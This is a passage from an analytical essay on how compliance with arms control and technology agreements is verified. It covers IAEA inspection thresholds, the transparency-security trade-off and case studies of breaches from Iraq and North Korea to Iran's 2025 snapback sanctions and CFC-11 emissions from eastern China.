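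The table overstates the chance of detection if the cheat can move or hide things. If, half the time, the cheat clears out an illicit site before inspectors arrive, 20 visits have only a 41 percent chance of success. Suppose there is one illicit workshop and inspectors visit 20 new sites every month. If the workshop stays where it is, they are certain to find it within five months. If it can move to a site they have already visited, they have to draw from all 100 sites each month, and their chance of finding it within five months falls to 67 percent. If the workshop is not on the list, they will never find it by sampling from the list.

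The IAEA's glossary describes similar tricks, such as a government borrowing nuclear material from one plant to fill a gap at another during an inspection, or putting dummy fuel in place of what it took. Sealing containers between visits, inspecting several plants on the same day and giving little notice make these tricks harder, but they also make the checks more intrusive.

### The Agency's numbers

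The IAEA uses figures to define how much checking is enough. The significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses during production. The conversion time is its estimate of how long it would take to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20 percent uranium-235, the kind of uranium a bomb needs.

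| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The inspection goal for each plant has a quantity part and a timeliness part. To meet the quantity part, inspectors must do enough to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity or more over an accounting period, and that nobody secretly produced bomb material at the plant. To meet the timeliness part, they must do enough to conclude that nobody abruptly diverted that much during the calendar year. The time available for detection should roughly match the conversion time, so inspectors have to check plutonium metal far more often than low-enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for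 Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces guidance that allows more time in countries where the Agency has concluded that there is no undeclared material.

These technical figures involve a good deal of judgment. The conversion times assume that a government already has the plants it needs, has tested the process and has built the rest of the bomb, which is far too pessimistic for most countries. The Agency's older inspection criteria nevertheless assumed that any country might have such plants. The Agency now draws up a separate plan for each country. Someone also has to choose how likely detection should be. One example in the glossary is a check of fresh fuel that has a 50 percent chance of catching a gross defect.

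How much checking is enough also depends on how strict the limit is. Coe and Vaynman point out that holding a technically skilled country to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to zero, because a few secret bombs change the balance of power less when everyone knows the country already has a hundred.

The Agency promises "credible assurances" rather than certainty, and it words its yearly conclusions accordingly. For 2024, it concluded that nuclear material "in selected facilities" in the five officially recognized nuclear powers, including the United States and China, had stayed in peaceful use or had left the safeguards system as the agreements allow, according to *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* in Nuclear Engineering International.

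### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. The two sides argued for years over how many inspections to allow.

In August 1960 Moscow proposed three inspections a year in response to an American suggestion of 20, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. A year later it withdrew the offer, saying that the West wanted to send "NATO spies". By the end of 1962 it was again willing to accept two or three. Kennedy (1963) wrote in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that Washington had lowered its request from 12 to 20 inspections to 8 to 10. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had already offered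 two to four. The negotiator denied it, and the conversations took place without an interpreter, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

In February 1963 the United States asked for seven inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests. In April the Western ambassadors in Moscow offered 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year, according to a newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive. In July Khrushchev refused any inspections. Three weeks later the American, British and Soviet governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests, the only kind that seemed to require inspections.

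Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that the figures of three and seven inspections each reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from "a technical expert wielding a seismograph". The record largely supports this. While American policy was to require ten inspections, the head of the US arms control agency privately considered six acceptable, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File*. But the science also mattered. The Harvard Crimson's article *Towards a Test Ban* (March 1963) linked the lower American demand to advances in detection.

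The model shows why the science could not settle the number of inspections. If, for example, seismometers left 20 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test, three random inspections would have a 15 percent chance of finding it and seven would have a 35 percent chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Three inspections are enough if T is 5, but even seven are too few if T is 21. The choice between three and seven matters only if the gain from a secret test lies between those values.

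In June 1963 Kennedy asked for a summary of what the Russians could gain from five to seven years of secret underground testing. Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded the request in his diary, which the National Security Archive holds. An adviser mentioned a reassuring British paper on the subject.

Domestic opponents can use this kind of uncertainty to block an agreement. In *The Politics of Verification*, a study of the test ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton, Gallagher finds that the dominant American assumptions about verification shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered agreement. One dispute was about muffling, which meant setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken the tremor. Daley explains that muffling had a real effect, but its importance depended on the geology, the difficulty of digging the cavity and the other traces a cheat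 would leave. Opponents of a ban emphasized the conditions that made cheating easiest, while supporters emphasized those that made it hardest. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard for verification followed from the evidence alone.

### When access helps an enemy

Kennedy told Khrushchev that he did not fully understand why inspections caused the Soviet Union so much difficulty. Coe and Vaynman offer a general explanation. Access that proves compliance also reveals secrets an adversary can use, a problem they call the transparency-security trade-off.

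In their model, state A monitors state B, which might secretly build new weapons. As in the earlier model, B benefits from cheating if monitoring falls below a minimum level. That level rises with the chance that B's secret effort succeeds quickly and with the advantage the new weapons would bring.

Monitoring also has an upper limit, because the more B opens up, the more A learns about B's weaknesses, until A would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement. If A needs a 60 percent chance of detecting cheating but would exploit the access required for anything above 40 percent, no level of monitoring works. If A needs only a 40 percent chance and would not exploit the access until detection rose above 60 percent, any level between the two works. If access revealed only whether B was complying, there would be no upper limit, and the two sides could always make a deal,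 however tempting cheating was.

Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs by 1996, at least for the time being, but never let inspectors fully confirm this. To do so, the inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programs and also protected Saddam personally. At the time, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors mostly at these sensitive places, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

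Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces because inspectors would have seen how small its stocks of war material were. France insisted on inspections because it feared a secret German buildup. The Washington Naval Treaty needed no inspections, because large warships took years to build in yards that spies and journalists could watch. The British Admiralty accepted that it might miss small violations, like the extra tonnage on some ships mentioned earlier, because "large excess would be readily detected".

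Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile enough to escape satellites. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and radar. Under the INF Treaty that followed, a sensor at one missile plant showed whether each departing missile was a banned type without revealing anything about the design of the permitted ones.

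The Soviet leadership had also come to believe that its generals resisted inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspections would embarrass them without weakening the country. So the severity of the trade-off depends partly on who is judging it.

Coe and Vaynman suggest other ways around the problem, such as a neutral monitor that reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust the monitor, and the CIA's penetration of the UN inspectors in Iraq shows why they might not. Daley wants monitoring systems to have "filterability", meaning that the inspected side can verify what data they collect, keep and pass on. A neutral monitor could earn some trust that way, but intelligence agencies could still combine its reports with information from other sources.

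The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that does not show that the trade-off caused them. A government that does not want a deal can always claim to fear spies, so the evidence is strongest where officials admitted the problem in private, as the British did about their stocks.

### Which technologies are hardest to check?

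*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Almost every military technology has civilian counterparts, and the paper argues that two features of this overlap affect how severe the trade-off is.

Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where and how they deploy it, and how quickly they can convert a civilian version into a weapon. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to check more closely. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which depends on its range of uses and its cost. When integration is high, an inspector checking one thing also sees many others.

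Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies as high or low on each feature. Some changed category over time, which gives 29 cases.

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles. 2 cases: long-range rockets since 1970, space technology before 1970 | Inspections are risky, but intelligence or limited visits can be enough. 16 cases, including warships and aircraft |
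| **Hard to tell apart** | Close inspection is necessary but tolerable. 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology | The "dead zone", where checking is both necessary and too revealing. 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 |

Nuclear plants need close inspection because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also make bomb fuel, and a satellite photograph proves little about which it is making. States can accept this inspection because the plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little else there. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they did not say that inspections would threaten their security more broadly.

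Space technology, by contrast, became harder to monitor. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell scientific satellites from possible weapons, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty contained no procedures for verifying its ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and satellites served both the armed forces and commerce. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a full ban, and that the inspections that might help would reveal too much.

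Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every weapon or weapon platform that states have used since the industrial revolution, and they checked their list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They left out components and means of production, such as semiconductors and high-performance computers, most of which would have fallen in the dead zone. Few governments had ever wanted to limit these, so including them would have made the argument look stronger than it is.

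The scores are judgments, since coders weighed separate signs for each technology and settled on a single high or low. The codebook also required them to note whether people at the time worried about telling military from civilian uses. Such worries are also part of the evidence that verification was an obstacle in the talks, so the same document could count toward both the cause and the effect.

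Chemical and biological weapons show how much Vaynman and Volpe's argument depends on how they classify each technology. Specialized military units handled both, and both are closely related to technology used throughout civilian industry. They nevertheless classify chemical technology as having few uses, because its military role was narrow, and place modern biotechnology in the dead zone. If they had classified chemical technology by its civilian uses, the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspections, would be evidence against their argument.

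The dead zone also contains one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe think it supports their theory because it had major verification problems. That is reasonable, but it makes the prediction hard to refute, since both a failed negotiation and a treaty that nobody can verify count as support.

The category with the best prospects has only two cases, and explanations of one differ. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in the SALT talks of the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because the armed forces had moved missiles into silos while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open launch pads. Vaynman co-wrote both accounts, and both may be right, but we can't tell from one case how much each change contributed.

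The framework holds everything else equal, including the balance of power, domestic politics and whether either side wants an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes willingness the first condition, ahead of verification. Vaynman's later *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues, according to New Books Network's summary, that the uncertainty following a change of leader or social unrest can open the way to arms control. The anti-satellite talks are a test of how far technology matters on its own, because relations between the superpowers worsened sharply after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the talks had stalled before the invasion, and that the two governments signed a missile agreement, SALT II, in June 1979. This makes it harder to blame bad relations alone, at least for the first round.

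For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting use instead of possession. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, for example, prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. A battlefield attack is much easier to notice than a stockpile, but the other parties can respond only after the harm has occurred.

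## What happened when earlier technology agreements were broken?

According to the model, an agreement should hold if others are likely to notice a breach and the offender then loses more than it gained. We can roughly test this against eight cases in which a government broke a technology agreement or was seriously accused of doing so. For each case, we need to know what the agreement banned, how its members checked compliance, how the breach came to light, who judged it and what followed. The sample is skewed because it leaves out undiscovered breaches and those that governments decided not to risk.

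### Iraq

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), all but five members promise not to make nuclear weapons and to put their nuclear material under IAEA inspection. Iraq joined in 1969. About twice a year, inspectors checked the reactor fuel it had declared at Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad, and found everything in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb in other buildings there that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. The scientists enriched uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War and few analysts expected anyone to revive.

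Iraq's secret nuclear program came to light because an American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in early 1991, and the Security Council made inspections throughout Iraq a condition of the ceasefire. A defector described the program's electromagnets, and in June inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The secret work had grown after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, so it had gone undetected for about ten years. The inspectors also learned that in August 1990 Iraq had started a rush program to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel. Iraq might have finished the extraction in the six months between inspections if allied bombing had not interrupted it.

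The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iraq in breach of its inspection agreement in July 1991, and the Security Council condemned the breach a month later. Inspectors then spent several years removing the bomb material and destroying the equipment, and as far as anyone knows Iraq never restarted its nuclear weapons program. But Iraq returned to compliance under exceptional circumstances. It had just lost a war, was under a near-total trade embargo, and faced inspectors with powers that governments do not normally accept. Even then, doubts remained, and the United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

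The IAEA's lasting response was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors access to any building on a nuclear site, sometimes at two hours' notice. Inspectors may also swab surfaces for traces of undeclared work, and governments must report activities such as making parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. With these powers, inspectors could have entered the other buildings at Tuwaitha. But each government has to accept the protocol separately and can stop applying it. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times during a dispute.

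### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. The inspectors used radioactive decay in their samples to date the work, and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium more than once. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that seemed to contain undeclared waste. When the IAEA demanded access to them in February 1993, North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

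The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found North Korea in breach in April 1993, less than a year after the first inspections, and reported it to the Security Council. China opposed sanctions, and the Council only called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making bomb material. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years.

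In 2002 the American government accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and fuel oil deliveries under the 1994 agreement stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993. The other members have never settled whether this was legal. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006. North Korea has since tested five more and probably has several dozen weapons.

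Critics of the 1994 deal with North Korea argue that it rewarded a violator that went on cheating, while defenders say it kept the plutonium plants shut. I think both are right about different parts of the nuclear program. But stopping the oil shipments ended the freeze on the plutonium plants, the part of the deal that worked. North Korea then extracted enough plutonium for several bombs from 8,000 fuel rods that inspectors had been guarding.

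### Iran and snapback

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, and in 2006 the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when Iran did not comply, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

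In July 2015 Iran made a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from UN sanctions, and the limits were due to expire in stages, ending on 18 October 2025, according to Security Council Report (2025), an independent group that follows the UN Security Council. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent uranium-235, while a bomb needs about 90 percent. Inspectors monitored the enrichment plants continuously, and a Security Council body had to approve sales of nuclear-related goods to Iran.

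The negotiators worried that if Iran cheated, a permanent member of the UN Security Council would veto new sanctions, so they added a procedure called snapback. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association describes it in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back*. Any of the six powers could notify the Council of "significant nonperformance". Within 10 days, the Council's president had to propose a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If the Council did not adopt it within 30 days of the notice, the old sanctions returned. The complaining country could veto the resolution, but no country could veto the return of the sanctions.

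This had drawbacks. A complaining country was supposed to try the deal's own dispute procedure first, but it did not have to convince anyone that a breach had occurred. One government's mistaken or insincere accusation could therefore end the deal, a strong version of the false-alarm problem. The penalty also could not be scaled to the breach, because all the earlier UN sanctions returned together. The option to reimpose them was also due to expire.

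The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019. In 2020 the United States tried to restore UN sanctions through the snapback procedure. The Security Council's president refused to act on the American notice because the United States was no longer a participant, but *Letter dated 21 September 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (U.S. Mission to the United Nations, 2020) asserted that the procedure was complete. Because the United States had left first, Iran could present its breaches as reciprocity. The Europeans had to choose between tolerating the breaches and ending the agreement, and they waited six years before ending it.

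Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), they cited a stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the limit. China, Iran and Russia replied that the European countries had lost the right to complain by siding with the United States after its withdrawal and by keeping some sanctions of their own. Davenport points out that the Europeans would have lost the mechanism if they had waited until October. The expiry date therefore gave them a reason to trigger it even though talks were still going on.

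The UN Security Council resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran got four of the nine votes it needed on 18 September. A Chinese and Russian proposal to extend the nuclear deal by six months also got four, and the sanctions returned on 28 September without anyone needing to use a veto. The sanctions include an arms embargo, asset freezes and limits on missile work, according to PBS's *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran snapback sanctions*.

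China and Russia maintain that the UN sanctions on Iran ended for good on 18 October 2025, and they have used Security Council procedures to stop the sanctions from working. The committee that oversees the sanctions decides by consensus. By June 2026 it had held no meetings, and it had approved neither new names for the sanctions list nor the eight experts proposed to monitor compliance (Security Council Report, *Iran*, 2026). It still had no chair in September, when the Russian ambassador promised to prevent the return of sanctions "under any circumstances" (The National, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). The American government accuses Russia of breaking the arms embargo by sending Iran attack helicopters in January 2026, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster.

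Davenport had expected the restored sanctions to have little economic effect anyway, because American sanctions had already ended most of the trade. She had also warned that the Council depends on its members to carry out its decisions. Snapback prevented Russia and China from vetoing the restored sanctions, but no wording could force the two countries to apply them.

### Force against a violator

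The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement on 12 June 2025 because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The UN Charter permits force only in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. Israel said it was defending itself against an imminent threat, but the Arms Control Association calls the strikes illegal.

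The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants. Iran then kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, and the IAEA lost track of the country's enriched uranium. Before the attack, the Agency had estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent, or about ten of its significant quantities. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. By February 2026 they were relying on commercial satellite images, which showed vehicles near a storage tunnel at Isfahan but not what the vehicles were doing there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

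On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again, and the opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. News reports differ on how heavily this second war hit the nuclear sites. A ceasefire in April led to a June memorandum signed by the American and Iranian presidents. Iran was to dilute its stockpile under IAEA supervision while the United States waived sanctions, according to WSOC-TV's *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (2026). The memorandum later collapsed, partly over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, as Yeni Safak's *Iran and US exchange messages via Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says* reports.

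On 9 September 2026 the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against. It had delayed this step three times since its June 2025 finding of non-compliance, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organization, called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could block any action, according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

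By mid-November inspectors could visit only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, and nobody had verified Iran's enriched uranium stockpile for about 18 months. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports that Iran, Russia and China declared that full inspections would have to wait for an end to the attacks and a credible guarantee against new ones. Okaz's *إيران تتحدى الوكالة الذرية وترفض تفتيش منشآتها النووية* reports that Iranian officials also claim the information inspectors gather could help an enemy plan more strikes. Whether or not the claim is sincere, the trade-off between transparency and security is sharp, because Iran's enemies have already bombed sites that inspectors used to visit.

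At the start of December the United States was still blockading Iran's ports, and President Trump said it no longer needed an agreement, according to CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*. A few days later Iran's foreign minister mentioned an internal debate about changing the country's nuclear doctrine. He said the religious ruling against nuclear weapons had belonged to the late supreme leader, according to Garowe Online's *Iran claims five tankers hit in Hormuz*.

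Whether force worked depends on its purpose. In October the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, saw no sign that Iran was repairing or rebuilding its damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). But the outside world knows much less about Iran's uranium than it did before the bombing. Earlier strikes also had mixed results. Iraq expanded its secret program after Israel bombed Osirak. Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and as far as anyone knows Syria did not rebuild it. Four years after that strike, the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, but the Security Council took no action.

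### The INF Treaty and a disputed missile

The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each side inspected the other's bases and kept a permanent team at the gates of one of its missile plants. These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and after that each side had to rely on national technical means, such as satellites.

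The United States believed that Russia began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. In 2018 the American director of national intelligence described how Russia had allegedly hidden it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty allowed tests of sea-based missiles at any range from fixed launchers on land. He said Russia tested the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, and then over shorter distances from a mobile one. Each kind of test looked legal by itself, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

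American diplomats raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly the next year. Russian officials at first claimed not to know which missile they meant. They later acknowledged the 9M729 but said its range was 480 kilometers. They also accused the United States of building missile defense sites in Eastern Europe that could launch banned cruise missiles. The treaty had a joint commission for such disputes, but it could not decide anything unless both sides agreed. NATO governments endorsed the American finding in December 2018.

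The United States accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with a new missile. It blacklisted two Russian companies and, as the treaty allowed, started research on a similar missile of its own. When Russia did not give way, the United States gave six months' notice, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Russia kept its missile, and within weeks the United States tested a type that the treaty had banned.

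The threat to end cooperation seems to have failed because the offender valued the missile more than the treaty. But the Americans may not have minded losing the treaty either. China had never joined and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range, so the treaty restricted the United States in Asia but not its main rival there. A threat to leave deters less if the other side suspects you want to leave anyway.

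### New START after the inspections stopped

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The two countries also exchanged data on their forces and notified each other of changes.

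The New START inspections stopped by mutual agreement in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, according to Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official, and suspended its part in the treaty in February 2023. President Putin demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that Britain and France join arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Russia announced this breach, so nobody had to detect it. The United States declared Russia in breach and stopped sharing its own data in return.

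Russia still promised to respect the treaty's limits, but American intelligence could check that promise only from a distance. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the State Department saw no large-scale activity above the limits. But the department's 2024 report stated that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of that year. An excess that small would have changed little militarily, but the possibility gave American critics of the treaty another reason not to trust Russia.

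In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended, without verification. Trump called it a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Schneider gives little weight to such an offer from a country that had already broken the treaty.

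For now, only reciprocity limits the two arsenals, and it may work better here than elsewhere because each side could respond fairly quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load nuclear weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, and add several hundred warheads to its submarines within many months. If both countries loaded everything they could, their arsenals could nearly double. A cheater would therefore have only a brief lead, provided the other side noticed.

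The American government wants a new treaty that also covers China. According to Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and China insists that they make deep cuts first. On 19 November 2026 the three countries' leaders agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no limits. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests starting with advance notice of missile launches, which Russia already exchanges with both the United States and China.

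### Chemical weapons in Syria

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks members' declarations and watches them destroy their stocks. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another, but none has ever done so.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of attack. In August 2013 the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States prepared to bomb Syria. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan under which Syria would join the convention and give up its chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014, during the civil war.

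Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete, and OPCW staff spent years questioning its gaps. Attacks with chlorine began in 2014. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chlorine as a weapon but allows it for uses such as treating water, so inspectors could not simply have removed it all.

Victims and samples revealed the attacks within days, but naming the attacker took much longer. The OPCW's fact-finding team could establish only whether chemical weapons had been used. A separate investigation with the United Nations blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, the first about two years after it happened. That investigation ended when Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017. The OPCW's members then voted 82 to 24 to let its own staff name those responsible, and in 2020 a new team held the Syrian air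 force responsible for three attacks. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights.

The OPCW could do little more by itself. It can recommend collective measures to its members and bring a case to the Security Council, where Russia protected Syria. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase in 2017, and in 2018 it bombed suspected chemical sites with Britain and France. President Assad's government never admitted the chemical attacks. After rebels overthrew it in December 2024, the new authorities invited the inspectors in, and the OPCW has since listed more than 100 sites it suspects were linked to the old program.

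The threat of force succeeded in getting Syria to give up its declared chemical weapons, which it had previously refused even to acknowledge. Later chemical attacks suggest that the threat faded once Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and Russian forces were fighting on its side.

### The Soviet biological program

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

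The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons program just as the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organization whose institutes also made vaccines and other legitimate products. In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible. In 1994, American and Russian researchers showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

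Proof that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989 and described the secret weapons program. The American and British governments pressed Soviet leaders about it largely in private, because the two sides were also negotiating over missiles and the future of Europe. President Yeltsin admitted the program in 1992 and ordered an end to it. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories. The American government still says that Russia has an offensive biological weapons program.

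From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that visits would not catch a determined cheat and would put commercial and defense secrets at risk. Both objections had some force. A laboratory can clean out a fermenter in hours, for example. But without the protocol, the convention has had no inspectors or routine checks. A working group on strengthening the convention started meeting in 2023 and has verification on its agenda, but it works by consensus, so any member can block it.

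### CFC-11 from eastern China

The Montreal Protocol required all its members to stop producing CFC-11, an ozone-depleting gas used mainly to make insulating foam, by 2010. Each government reports its own production, and the reported total had been close to zero since 2006. Two scientific networks, which were not set up to monitor compliance, also measure the gas in the air around the world. CFC-11 has no natural source and lasts for decades in the atmosphere, so new production eventually shows up in their measurements.

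In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka and colleagues (2018) found that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, then only about half as fast. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also widened, which indicated a northern source. At Mauna Loa, Hawaii, CFC-11 began to arrive together with other industrial pollutants, which suggested that they came from the same region. The team estimated that emissions had risen by about a quarter, or 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year. Changes in atmospheric circulation could have accounted for up to half of that increase, but the rest suggested illegal production.

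In summer 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 in foam because it was cheaper and worked better than the substitutes. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) then traced the gas using stations in South Korea and Japan, which recorded brief peaks when the wind blew from certain directions. Modeling where that air had come from showed that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise in emissions. Nobody has located the rest with confidence, because the stations can't detect emissions from much of the world.

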